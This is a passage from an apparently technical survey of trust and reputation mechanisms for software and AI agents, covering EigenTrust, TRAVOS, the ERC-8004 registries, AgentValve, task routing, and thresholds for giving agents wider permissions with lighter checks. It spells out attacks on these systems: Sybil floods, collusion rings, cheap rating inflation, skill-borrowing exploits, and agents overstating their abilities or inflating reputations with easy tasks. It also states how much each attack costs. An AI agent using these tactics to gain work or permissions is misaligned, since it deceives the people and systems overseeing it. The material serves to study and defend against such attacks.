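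A trustor needs time to learn which witnesses are reliable. In a market where half the witnesses lied and the trustor had dealt with each witness only ten times, adding reports to its direct evidence made its scores less accurate. The problem disappeared at 20 dealings per witness, but a trustor that rarely hears from the same witness twice may never reach that number.

TRAVOS limits how much each liar can change a score, but an attacker who can create witnesses freely can get around this by continually creating new ones. With five ranges, a witness with no history starts with a ρ of 0.2. If it claims 1,000 successes and no failures, TRAVOS counts the report as only about 1.1 successes and 0.4 failures. But a hundred such reports would raise an unknown agent's score from 0.5 to 0.73.

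### EigenTrust: one score for the whole network

TRAVOS requires each trustor to learn about each witness for itself. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, took a different approach in 2003. Their method gives every agent in a file-sharing network one score that all the others use. Each agent's ratings count in proportion to its own score, on the theory that agents that share good files probably also report honestly. The scores satisfy the equation:

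t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

Here t is the list of scores, which add up to 1. C is a table of ratings whose entry in row i and column j, cᵢⱼ, is the share of agent i's total rating that it gives to agent j. To calculate cᵢⱼ, agent i subtracts its bad downloads from j from its good ones, replaces a negative result with 0, and divides by the sum of its results for all agents. Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying it by t adds up the trust each agent receives. The list p divides a total weight of 1 among a few *pre-trusted* agents, such as the network's founders, and gives all others 0. The constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust returns to the pre-trusted agents at each step.

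Since t appears on both sides, a computer starts with t equal to p, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new t, and repeats until the scores stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, this took fewer than ten rounds.

An agent's score is the share of time that a random walker through the network would spend at that agent. At each step, with probability 1 − a, the walker moves from the current agent to one that this agent rates, chosen in proportion to the ratings. With probability a, the walker jumps to a pre-trusted agent instead.

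Consider four agents, with a = 0.2. A is the only pre-trusted agent and rates only B. B has had eight more good downloads than bad from A and two more good than bad from M1, so it gives 0.8 of its rating to A and 0.2 to M1. M1 and M2 are colluders that rate only each other. Writing each agent's name for its score, the equation becomes:

A = 0.8 × 0.8B + 0.2

B = 0.8A

M1 = 0.8 × (0.2B + M2)

M2 = 0.8M1

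Substituting the second line into the first gives A = 0.512A + 0.2, so A is 0.41 and B is 0.33. The last two lines give 0.15 for M1 and 0.12 for M2. These two colluders hold about 26% of all trust, although only one honest agent rates either of them, and it gives them only a fifth of its rating.

If a is 0, the walker never jumps. Once it moves from B to M1, it can never return, because the colluders rate only each other. A and B lose a fifth of their remaining trust every two steps. After 20 steps the colluders hold 89% of the trust, and eventually they hold all of it.

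The colluders' total depends on how much trust enters their group and how fast it leaves. At each step they gain (1 − a) × 0.2B and lose a share a of what they have. Their holdings stop changing when the two are equal:

colluders' total = (1 − a)/a × 0.2B

With a = 0.2, this is 4 × 0.2 × 0.33, or 26%. The formula doesn't include the number of colluders, so if M1 and M2 created a thousand more identities and rated them all highly, the group would still hold 26%, split more ways. It could increase its share only by persuading A or B to rate it more highly.

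Raising a to 0.5 cuts the colluders' total to 6%, but A then holds five-eighths of all trust. As a rises, the scores depend more on the designers' original choice of whom to trust and less on what agents have experienced. The designers can also choose wrongly. If they had divided p equally between A and M1, with a = 0.2, the colluders would hold 63%. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted agent may belong to a colluding group, and suggest choosing very few.

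An EigenTrust score is not a probability of success. The scores add up to 1, so a typical score shrinks as the network grows, even if every agent is reliable. Replacing negative ratings with 0 also means that an agent rates a peer that cheated it the same as a peer it has never met.

### EigenTrust against colluders

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, groups that simply praised one another gained little. When 40% of agents were malicious and downloaders chose sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fake. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest agents, which were set to share a fake file by mistake 5% of the time.

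Colluders did better if they sometimes behaved well. When malicious agents sent real files half the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. Colluders were more efficient still when they divided the work, with some sharing only good files and using the trust they earned to praise accomplices that shared only fake ones. For about 500 good uploads, the group achieved around 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each member mixed good and bad files. The members that give the praise are hard to catch because their own files are always good.

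The simulations included up to 70% malicious agents, but they assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly. In the proposed system, several other agents calculate each agent's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues note that a single colluding group making up more than 40% of the network could influence that calculation.

Low scores can also lead to false accusations of collusion. *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) points out that colluders tend to get low scores, but so do honest agents that are not very good at their work. The two are especially easy to confuse when several colluding groups distort the scores at once.

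Their remedy is to group agents by how they rate one another, remove the groups with the lowest average scores, and recalculate. In an example with eight agents, agents 7 and 8 are honest but mediocre, and everyone rates them 0.4. Agents 3 and 4 collude, as do agents 5 and 6, who also rate 3 and 4 very highly. At first, the honest pair and agents 3 and 4 both average 0.12, while agents 5 and 6 average 0.06. After the method removes agents 5 and 6, the honest pair rises to 0.14 and agents 3 and 4 fall to 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.11, the method then removes agents 3 and 4 and keeps the honest pair. A cut-off of 0.13 would have removed the honest pair in the first round.

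Cotronei and colleagues compared the grouping method with their own earlier variant of EigenTrust, which picks the pre-trusted agents automatically and flags agents with low scores. In simulated networks of 10,000 agents, between 15% and 77% of the agents that the variant flagged were really colluding, depending on how many colluders there were. For the grouping method, the figure was between 89% and 98%, but a run took about 1,700 seconds instead of 100. The comparison did not include the original EigenTrust, and a person still has to choose the cut-off.

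### Sybil identities and whitewashing

The attack on TRAVOS with a hundred new witnesses is much easier if one party can pose as all of them. Such false identities are called *Sybil identities*, after John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002). They can praise their owner's agents or blame its rivals, and if they outnumber the honest witnesses, a rule that relies on the majority of reports gives no protection.

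EigenTrust limits what Sybils gain by praising one another, but attackers can exploit how it treats newcomers. New agents start with a score of 0, so the system sends 10% of downloads to agents with no score, because otherwise nobody would choose them. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of identities and discard each one after it sends a single fake file. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that almost nobody selects them.

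Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new identity solve a puzzle that people can solve and computers can't. That was reasonable for file-sharing in 2003, but in a network of software agents it would also keep out the honest participants, because they are programs too.

When agents can easily create new identities, they can also whitewash, which means escaping a bad score by returning under a new name. An agent gains from this whenever a newcomer's score is higher than its own. In the basic beta model, for example, an agent with three successes and nine failures scores 0.29 and can return at 0.5. SPORAS, an older reputation system that Huynh and colleagues review, prevents this by starting newcomers at the lowest possible score, but an honest newcomer then has the same score as the worst cheat.

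Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, argue that poor treatment of newcomers is unavoidable when agents can change identities freely. If a group treats newcomers well, an agent can cheat, change its name and be treated well again. To deter this, all newcomers, including honest ones, have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a reputation. For example, if cheating once brings a gain of 10 and poor treatment reduces a newcomer's payoff by 2 per round, the poor treatment has to last at least five rounds.

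Friedman and Resnick studied a game in which many players meet at random, have limited lifetimes, can change their identities, and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no stable arrangement in this game produces significantly more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. A designer can instead charge an entry fee or tie each identity to a verified person or company. A fee keeps out honest agents that cannot afford it, and verification requires someone whom all participants trust.

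### The ERC-8004 agent registries

A public rating system for AI agents launched in January 2026 with few of these defences. It follows ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another lets anyone rate any agent except one that they own or operate. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch to May 13, 2026. They also collected the files that agents published about themselves, the fees for each transaction, and payments to agents.

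| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
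| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents did not appear to offer anything. Many were placeholders, and 53% of those on Ethereum had no link to a file describing them.

Even honest ratings are hard to interpret because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. The registry contains scores out of 5 and out of 100, yes-or-no answers, and revenue in dollars. Ratings with the same label can also use different scales. Averaging these numbers gives a result with no clear meaning.

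The registry's built-in summary does calculate a plain average, and it accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to 0. Limiting ratings to 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to raise the average to 90 by adding k ratings of 100. The attacker needs:

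k ≥ n × (90 − m)/(100 − 90)

An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more. Most agents had so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Moving a typical agent past 90 therefore cost at most about five cents, the price of a single rating. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of the attack.

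Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings cited neither a payment nor a task as evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers also checked payment records on the Base blockchain. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent a payment of the relevant kind to anyone.

To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to its original funder and flagged reviewers who shared one. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers had written 96% of the ratings. The largest groups also behaved like automated programs, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same few scores and labels.

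Some flagged reviewers may be independent, because a shared funder doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts. The funder could be a company that pays many unrelated customers. Coordination is more likely in the largest groups, which also have repeated scores and labels, than in a small group that shares only a funder.

When the researchers removed the flagged ratings, 247 rated agents on Ethereum, 3,356 on BNB Smart Chain and 24,822 on Base had no ratings left. Among agents that kept some ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

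The standard's designers did not intend the raw average to serve as a trust score. In the specification, they warn that the average is vulnerable to Sybils, and they leave whoever uses the ratings to choose reliable reviewers. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to make this choice did not yet exist and would have to work from the same ratings.

### Making false ratings more expensive

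Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This should work well against false blame, because an attacker would have to buy something from each agent it wanted to discredit. It is weaker against false praise, because two colluders can rate each other highly after passing the same money back and forth in purchases, paying only transaction fees.

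They also suggest replacing the average with the median, the middle rating, which a single extreme rating cannot move far. An attacker would need to supply about half of all ratings to do that. This protects an agent with a thousand honest ratings, but the average rated agent on Base had about four, so a few fake ones could still change its score. Limiting the total influence of all accounts with the same original funder would make Sybils less useful, though an attacker could fund them from different sources.

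A *stake* is a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes its rating. Xiong and colleagues propose that the stake should grow with the rating's influence, so that reviewers risk more when they change an important score. Someone still has to judge the dispute, which may be no easier than judging the original work.

Payments can encourage agents to report honestly, as well as punish those that lie. Huynh and colleagues describe a scheme by Jurca and Faltings in which broker agents bought reports and sold the resulting reputations. The payments were set so that agents that reported falsely gradually lost money and honest ones did not. This guarantee covered only reports that a partner had either cooperated or cheated, and might not hold for ratings with more than two levels.

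### AgentValve: limiting losses to dishonest agents

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) assumes that attackers will create as many identities and ratings as they like. Its system limits how much money honest agents can lose to these attackers. It builds on Bazaar, an earlier system for limiting fraud in online marketplaces.

AgentValve represents trust as a network of one-way links, each with a capacity measured in money. A link of 10 from A to B means A extends B 10 units of trust. An agent can pay a stranger only if a chain of links with enough free capacity leads from one to the other, though it may split the payment among several chains. The system reserves that capacity when the payment goes through, then releases it if the buyer is satisfied or neutral, or permanently removes it if the buyer complains.

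In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to a group that the malicious agent B controls. B creates four Sybil identities and connects them with links of capacity 1,000. Every payment from an honest agent to the group must still cross one of the two original links, so the honest agents never have more than 20 at risk. As in the EigenTrust case, connections among the colluders do not increase the trust that reaches them from outside.

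Reserving capacity lets a malicious buyer harm honest agents by paying through them and falsely complaining each time, which destroys capacity they need. To limit the damage, AgentValve gives a buyer capacity only after it has paid an honest seller and given good feedback. A complaint also destroys the buyer's own capacity. The system limits the number of links in a chain, and the total damage cannot exceed the amount the attacker has paid to honest sellers multiplied by one less than that limit. With a limit of four links, each dollar paid to honest sellers lets an attacker destroy at most three dollars of capacity.

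The researchers tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and on artificial data. Losses stayed within the calculated limit in attacks with up to 10,000 Sybils. Approving an ordinary payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. This fee is reasonable for a $50 purchase but too high for many agents on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in total.

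AgentValve also depends on pre-trusted agents. The first links start from a set of *TrustRoots*, which the system assumes are honest. A new seller pays a fee to receive its first link from one of them, which is a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. If a TrustRoot were dishonest, the guarantee would no longer hold as stated, because the roots are part of the honest group whose links set the limit.

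The limit also depends on how much trust honest agents choose to extend. A dishonest seller can serve them well for months, collect capacity from them, and then take payments without delivering until that capacity runs out. AgentValve caps how much the seller can take, but does not predict when this will happen.

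## Choosing which agent gets a task

The simplest way to turn trust scores into assignments is to give every task to the agent with the highest score. This *greedy* rule doesn't account for price or speed, never tries new agents, and keeps sending work to the top-scoring agent even when that agent already has more than it can finish.

### Weighing success, cost, time and quality

An agent that always finishes but often overcharges may suit urgent work but be a poor choice for routine work. A single trust score cannot represent this difference. In *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust* (Griffiths, 2005), each trustor keeps four scores for every trustee, estimating how likely the trustee is to complete a task, charge no more than expected, finish on time, and deliver the expected quality. After each task, the trustor raises or lowers each score depending on whether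 the trustee met that expectation.

To choose between candidates, the trustor combines these scores with each candidate's advertised price and quality. It first rounds each trust score up to one of, say, ten levels, so that tiny differences don't decide the matter. (This works only within a level. Griffiths's own example of a meaningless gap, 0.5 against 0.50001, falls across a boundary.) The trustor then raises each of the six factors to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

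value = f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × … × f₆^w₆

The weights add up to 1 and reflect what the trustor cares about. Because a low price is better, the price factor is the highest price among the candidates, plus 1, minus the candidate's own price. Griffiths gives an example with two candidates, here called X and Y:

| Factor | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Price (8 and 10) | 3 | 1 |
| Advertised quality | 9 | 8 |
| Trust in success | 0.93, level 10 | 0.42, level 5 |
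| Trust in cost | 0.63, level 7 | 0.95, level 10 |
| Trust in timeliness | 0.81, level 9 | 0.77, level 8 |
| Trust in quality | 0.42, level 5 | 0.71, level 8 |

If the trustor puts a weight of 0.2 on trust in success and 0.16 on each other factor, X scores higher than Y, 6.74 to 5.41. If it instead puts 0.3 each on trust in cost and trust in quality, 0.15 on each advertised figure and 0.05 on each of the other two factors, Y scores higher, 6.12 to 5.97. The trustor can change these weights from one task to the next without collecting new evidence.

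An agent's price factor depends on the other candidates. If a third candidate asks for 20, the price factors of X and Y become 13 and 11. With the original weights, X's lead over Y then shrinks from 25% to 7%, although neither agent has changed.

Griffiths tested the method in a simulation of 30 agents that each had 500 tasks to hand out. With a mix of reliable and unreliable agents, choosing by price alone led to 3,902 failures, while choosing at random led to fewer than 600. Keeping four scores instead of one overall trust score did not reduce failures, but quality was about 30% higher when the trustor used more than about 20 levels, though trustors also paid more for each completed task. With one overall score and no rounding, trustors typically sent all their work of a given kind to a single agent, because they treated every difference between scores as real.

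### Paying agents to report honestly

TRAVOS discounts witnesses whose earlier reports proved wrong. The trust-based mechanisms of Ramchurn et al. (2009) instead make lying unprofitable. A central organiser asks every agent for its costs and its private estimates of how reliable the others are. It combines the estimates into trust scores and chooses the assignment with the highest expected value after costs. Once the work is finished, it pays each agent according to the actual outcome.

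Suppose a job is worth 100 to a customer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A careful agent would spend 20 on the job and succeed 90% of the time, for an expected value of 90 − 20 = 70. A cheap agent would spend 10 and succeed 60% of the time, for an expected value of 50. An auction based only on cost would pick the cheap agent. A trust-based mechanism picks the careful one, then pays each agent:

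payment = value everyone else actually received − value they could have expected without this agent

Without the careful agent, the expected value is 50. The careful agent therefore receives 50 if it succeeds and owes 50 if it fails, for an average of 40. After its costs it makes 20, which is how much it improves on the cheap agent.

The cheap agent could try to win the job by claiming that the careful agent is unreliable. If it tells the truth, the others receive 70 on average. Its payment is that amount minus the 70 they could have expected without it, which is zero. If it lies and gets the job, the customer receives only 60 on average. Its payment is then 60 − 70 = −10, and after spending 10 on the job it has lost 20. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the cheap agent's own reports, so the agent can increase its income only by helping the organiser choose well.

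In this example, the cheap agent does no work, yet it receives 10 if the careful agent succeeds and owes 90 if the careful agent fails. These payments average out to zero, but an agent without reserves might still refuse to take part. Agents can also cheat by working together. If the cheap agent claims its cost is 60, the expected value without the careful agent drops to 0 and the careful agent's average profit rises from 20 to 70. The two can then share the extra 50.

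### Trying newcomers

An agent with 18 successes in 20 tasks has a beta score of 0.86, while a newcomer has 0.5. Under the greedy rule the newcomer never gets a task, even if it would succeed 99% of the time. The only way to learn how good the newcomer is is to give it a task, but that task is wasted if the newcomer is bad. Statisticians call this choice a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play.

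One solution is to set aside a fixed share of tasks for trying out agents. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) describes a simulation in which trustors pick a trustee at random 15% of the time and otherwise use the best one they know. This method is easy to build, but it keeps giving tasks to agents that have already failed many times.

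With Thompson sampling, a bandit rule, the trustor experiments more where there is more to learn. For each agent, it draws a random number from the beta distribution that describes the agent's record, then gives the task to the agent with the highest number. A newcomer with no record has a 14% chance of getting the next task when compared with the agent that has 18 successes in 20 tasks. If the newcomer succeeds, its chance of getting the following task rises to about 25%, and after three straight successes it is 42%. If its first task fails, the chance falls to about 2%. Other bandit rules rank agents by the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the cautious lower bound. This favours agents the trustor knows little about.

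These rules are vulnerable to Sybil identities, because every new identity gets its own random draw. With ten newcomers, the chance that at least one beats the established agent is 70%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. An attacker could take nearly all the work by registering often enough. A trustor can prevent this by capping newcomers' total share of tasks, as EigenTrust does at 10%, and using Thompson sampling only to choose among the newcomers. It can also give newcomers only tasks on which a failure would do little harm.

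### Routing by skill

Keeping a separate score for each kind of task leaves little evidence behind each one. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* tests a compromise in which an agent's results in related skills also count, at a reduced weight β. With one related skill, the formula is:

score = (n × x + β × m × y)/(n + β × m)

Here n is the number of tasks the agent has done in the skill that the new task requires, and x is its average result on them. For the related skill, these figures are m and y. The two skills have separate scores if β is 0 and share one score if β is 1.

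The first simulation had 12 agents with four skills. When agents differed widely and had only one result per skill, borrowing between skills reduced the average gap between the chosen agent and the best available one from 0.176 to 0.107 on a 0-to-1 scale. The benefit disappeared as agents built longer records. Borrowing made the choices worse when the skills had nothing in common.

They also analysed published results from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for payments and music. The 14 agents ran on older models such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The best single agent had an average score of 0.743. Sending each task to the agent with the best record in the relevant app would have raised this to 0.784, and picking the best agent for each task would have raised it to 0.933. On a harder set of tasks, choosing by app raised the average by only 0.010.

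Even the gain of 0.041 may be an overestimate, because the researchers used the same results to pick the best agent for each app and to score that choice. With 14 agents and about 24 tasks per app, some of the chosen agents probably came out on top by luck. When the researchers split the tasks by difficulty, the gain rose to between 0.06 and 0.09. They attribute the increase to weaker correlation between skills, but the split also meant that each score was based on only 9 to 12 results, which would make lucky picks more common.

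Borrowing also lets an attacker use an easy skill to win work that needs a hard one. Suppose an agent has a perfect record at taking notes and has never attempted a phone task. For phone tasks n is 0, so the formula becomes (β × m × 1)/(β × m), which equals 1. One successful note is therefore enough to give the agent a perfect score for phone tasks. Lowering β or limiting how many notes count makes no difference, because β and m cancel out. In a test on the AppWorld data, the system sent phone tasks to an agent that could not do them, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. Estimating β from the data didn't help either, because honest agents that are good at notes tend to be good at phone tasks too.

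The defence that worked ignores related skills until an agent has attempted at least one task in the required skill. An attacker can get around this by failing one phone task on purpose and then completing 64 notes. After two deliberate failures, 64 notes were not enough. The researchers tested no higher number, but by their formula 128 would be enough. The attack therefore remains possible, but it requires more notes with each failure on the attacker's record.

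The attack needs only one note because the formula leaves out the beta model's imaginary success and failure. If they were included and β were 0.1, one note would give a phone score of 0.52, and the attacker would need more than 80 notes to pass 0.9. Including them would also let an honest agent benefit from related experience the first time it tries a new skill, which the researchers' defence does not allow.

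### What agents claim about themselves

An agent with no track record can still describe its own abilities. Many language-model agents publish these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol or the Agent2Agent protocol, two standards that let one program find and call another. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that the listings explain how to request a service but have no field for how often the result is correct. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical listings.

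Mittal compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of markets in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"). Buyers will pay only an average price, so sellers of good products leave and average quality falls. Similarly, a provider that pays for a better model and more testing gets no more work than one that only claims to be good, so it has no reason to keep paying. In Mittal's simulation, half the providers began with a reliability of 0.92 and half with 0.55, but within a few rounds almost all were at 0.55.

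Mittal chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, and the decline depends on callers never learning from their results. A caller that has seen an agent do bad work can stop hiring it. The problem is therefore worst when a caller has not used an agent before, or when a provider changes the model behind a listing that callers already trust.

Providers no longer benefit from false claims once passing as reliable costs them more than they gain from it. Mittal suggests several ways to raise this cost. A listing could cite a dated, repeatable test, records could expire when the provider changes its model, and a caller could set test tasks whose answers it already knows. With five such tasks, an agent that is right 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting them all correct. An agent that is right 92% of the time has only a 66% chance, so a caller that required a perfect score would turn away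 about a third of the good agents. Allowing one mistake would admit 95% of the good agents and 26% of the bad ones.

Some false claims are unintentional. Mittal notes that language models judge their own competence poorly and can give a wrong answer with complete confidence. The threat of a penalty does not correct unintentional errors in a provider's listing, but test tasks can still expose the provider's weakness.

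Choosing agents by the quality they claim can give worse results than ignoring their claims. In Griffiths's simulation, unreliable agents tended to advertise high quality, and trustors that chose by advertised quality got the worst results of any method. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* cites a 2026 paper by Prakash in which choosing language-model agents by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random.

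### Letting agents turn work down

An agent's judgement of itself is more useful when it rests on feedback. In Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, the trustor doesn't choose a trustee at all. It broadcasts a request to nearby agents, and each one decides whether it is good enough for the job. To do this, an agent keeps a weight w for each combination of customer and task, and accepts the job if w is at least 0.5. After a job, it updates the weight from the customer's feedback:

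after a success: w + 0.1 × (1 − w)

after a failure: w − 0.1 × (1 − w)

The failure rule lowers an agent's weight slowly when the agent has been doing well. A failure lowers a weight of 0.5 by 0.05, but a weight of 0.95 by only 0.005. An agent at 0.95 would have to fail 25 times in a row before it stopped accepting the work. To deal with this, the 2025 version adds a rule that an agent classes itself as a bad provider if its latest job gave the customer no benefit or did harm. The agent then turns down all but the least demanding requests until it does a better job.

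Lygizou and Kalles compared the new version with FIRE in simulations with 100 providers, half of them harmful on average, and 500 customers. In a stable population, their model gave customers better results than FIRE in every interaction except the first. When 2% of providers changed type each round, it also did better after the first interaction. One likely reason is that a provider hears from every customer it serves, so it can learn about itself faster than any single customer can.

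FIRE caught up with the other model and ended slightly ahead when providers' performance drifted gradually. It also did better when up to 30% of providers were replaced each round, because new providers in the other model had to do tasks badly before they learned to refuse them.

These simulations assumed that every provider was honest and willing to work. A dishonest provider could ignore its weights and accept every task, and the customer would have no record on which to base a refusal. The method is safer when one operator owns all the agents and can store the weights where the agents cannot change them.

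### Overloading the best agents

Suppose two agents with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 can each finish ten tasks a round, and 16 tasks arrive. If trustors send all 16 to the more reliable agent, it finishes ten, of which 9.5 are good on average, and misses the deadline for the other six. Trustors that count late work as failure then record a success rate of 9.5/16, or 0.59, for that agent. Sending it ten tasks and the other agent six produces 9.5 + 5.1 = 14.6 good results on average and keeps each agent's recorded success rate in line with its reliability.

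Under the greedy rule, the mistake repeats if scores depend mainly on recent results. The weaker agent now has the better score, so it gets all 16 tasks in the next round. It produces 8.5 good results on time, its recorded rate falls to 0.53, and the work moves back to the stronger agent. Both agents' records are now wrong, although neither agent has become less reliable.

Yu found the same cycle in a simulation with 1,000 trustors and 200 trustees, half of which produced correct results 90% of the time. The reputations of these agents rose until they attracted too much work, fell as they missed deadlines, and then recovered, averaging about 0.53. In another run, agents regularly dropped overdue requests and told the trustors. Their average reputation was lower, at 0.43, because the bad ratings arrived sooner.

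Yu's remedy, called SWORD, is a central broker that takes account of how busy each agent is. With the settings in Yu's experiments and a steady reputation, the broker's rating of an agent works out as:

desirability = capacity − tasks waiting + 4 × reputation − 2.4

The broker starts with the most desirable agent, gives it as many tasks as it can finish in a round, and moves on to the next. In the example with 16 tasks and no queues, the stronger agent has a desirability of 11.4 and the weaker one 11.0, so the stronger agent gets ten tasks and the weaker one gets six. If the stronger agent already had one task waiting, its desirability would fall to 10.4 and the weaker agent would come first. A designer who cares more about quality than about waiting time can increase the weight on reputation.

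Yu compared SWORD with three trust-based rules from earlier research and with a system that ignored reputation and let workers take tasks first come, first served. The measure was the value of good results delivered on time, minus the cost of commissioning the work. SWORD did best, and first come, first served was second, well ahead of all three trust-based rules. First come, first served produced the lowest-quality results but finished far more of them on time. Two of the trust-based rules gave some workers up to 3% of all tasks, 30 times an equal share. In a run with a mixed population, reliable workers averaged 4,935 tasks each under SWORD, 1,852 under first come, first served, and between 520 and 807 under the other rules.

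The trust-based rules probably did poorly because of the heavy load. Yu's 50 requesters each kept about 40 tasks open at a time, or about 2,000 tasks for 1,000 workers. With only a few tasks, the best workers could have done them all. SWORD also needs to know every agent's capacity and queue, which a broker can measure in a closed system but may have to accept without checking in an open one.

Griffiths's separate scores would limit the damage to an overloaded agent's record. In the 16-task example, the stronger agent would keep a score of 0.95 for the work it finished, while its timeliness score would fall to 10/16, or 0.63. A trustor could then see that the agent does good work but is too busy for an urgent job.

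### Who is to blame in a delegation chain

An agent that receives a task may pass part of it to another agent, which may do the same. Mittal calculates that if three agents in a chain each do their part correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is correct only about 61% of the time. Baqueta and co-authors point out that most trust models treat delegation as a single step. They report that a model covering the whole chain worked particularly well when agents' behaviour changed over time.

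When a chain of agents produces a bad result, someone has to decide whose score should fall. Yu describes a builder agent that promises a customer a product by a certain date and needs a component from a supplier. If the component arrives too late, the builder records a failure by the supplier, but the customer would record a failure by the builder, the only agent it has dealt with.

Both records make sense for private scores. The customer wants to predict how its next job with the builder will go, which depends partly on the builder's suppliers. Lowering its score also gives the builder a reason to choose suppliers carefully and check their work.

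A shared reputation is harder to get right. If every agent in Mittal's chain is blamed for every bad result, each will have a recorded success rate of 61%, even though it does its own part correctly 85% of the time. An agent that often works in long chains will then look worse than an equally good one that works alone. But if only the agent that made the error is blamed, a delegator can give every task to the cheapest agent available without harming its own record.

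One way to avoid both problems is to score an agent separately for the work it does itself and for the results it delivers with others' help. The supplier's late component would lower the supplier's score for its own work, while the builder would lose only part of its score for delivered results. A customer would check the builder's score for its own work if the builder can do the job alone, and its score for delivered results if the job needs suppliers.

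To keep the scores separate, the system has to identify where each error began. If it stores what every agent received and returned, a checker can look for the first agent that received correct material and returned something wrong. This is easy when a component is late, because the delivery dates show which agent caused the delay. It is much harder when one agent left an important study out of a research report and the next drew a reasonable conclusion from what remained.

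## Giving trusted agents wider permissions and lighter checks

If an agent drafts emails well, its owner may let it send them, and may later stop reading them before they go out. Both steps save time but make a mistake more harmful. The trust score an agent should reach before each step depends on what the owner stands to gain and lose.

### Setting the threshold for a permission

Suppose a permission brings a gain of G each time the agent succeeds and a loss of L each time it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average result is pG − (1 − p)L. The owner comes out ahead when:

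p > L/(L + G)

If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 9, granting the permission breaks even at a score of 0.90. Under the beta model, an agent that never fails reaches that score after 8 successes. If a failure loses 99, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the agent needs 98 successes. An owner who uses the more cautious Wilson lower bound would wait for 35 successes in the first case and 381 in the second.

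The same formula can set a limit on how much an agent may risk. After s successes and f failures, the beta model puts the odds of success at s + 1 to f + 1, so the largest loss worth risking is:

limit = G × (s + 1)/(f + 1)

If G is 1, a newcomer may risk a loss of 1, and an agent with 98 successes and no failures may risk 99. One failure halves the limit to 49.5, and the agent needs 99 more successes to return it to 99.

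The threshold has to match the way the system calculates scores. With a forgetting factor below about 0.99, no agent can score 0.99. If each failure counts as w successes, scores settle below the true probability of success, and the correct threshold becomes L/(L + wG). For a loss of 9, a gain of 1 and a failure penalty w of 3, that is 0.75. An owner who kept the threshold at 0.90 would effectively be treating the loss of 9 as a loss of 27.

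The formula uses only the average result, so an owner that would go bankrupt from a single loss of 99 needs a higher threshold. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that success at small stakes predicts conduct at large ones. A record of 98 payments of $1 shows that an agent can make payments, but it is weak evidence about what the agent would do with $10,000, because even a dishonest agent had little reason to steal a dollar. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Even an honest agent may do worse on large jobs if they are harder. A record of jobs of similar size would be better evidence, but the agent cannot build one until someone takes the risk of giving it such jobs.

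### When a check is worth its cost

A check lowers the threshold because it stops some failures before they do harm. Suppose it costs c per task and catches a share d of failures. The owner then comes out ahead when:

p > ((1 − d)L + c)/((1 − d)L + G)

For the permission with a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, adding a check that catches 90% of failures but reduces the net gain by 0.2 per use lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.93. An agent can reach the lower threshold after 12 successes without a failure, instead of 98.

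The check is worth keeping as long as the average harm it prevents, (1 − p)dL, is greater than its cost. In this example, that holds until p reaches 0.998, which takes 444 clean successes. An agent may therefore deserve a permission long before its owner should stop checking its use.

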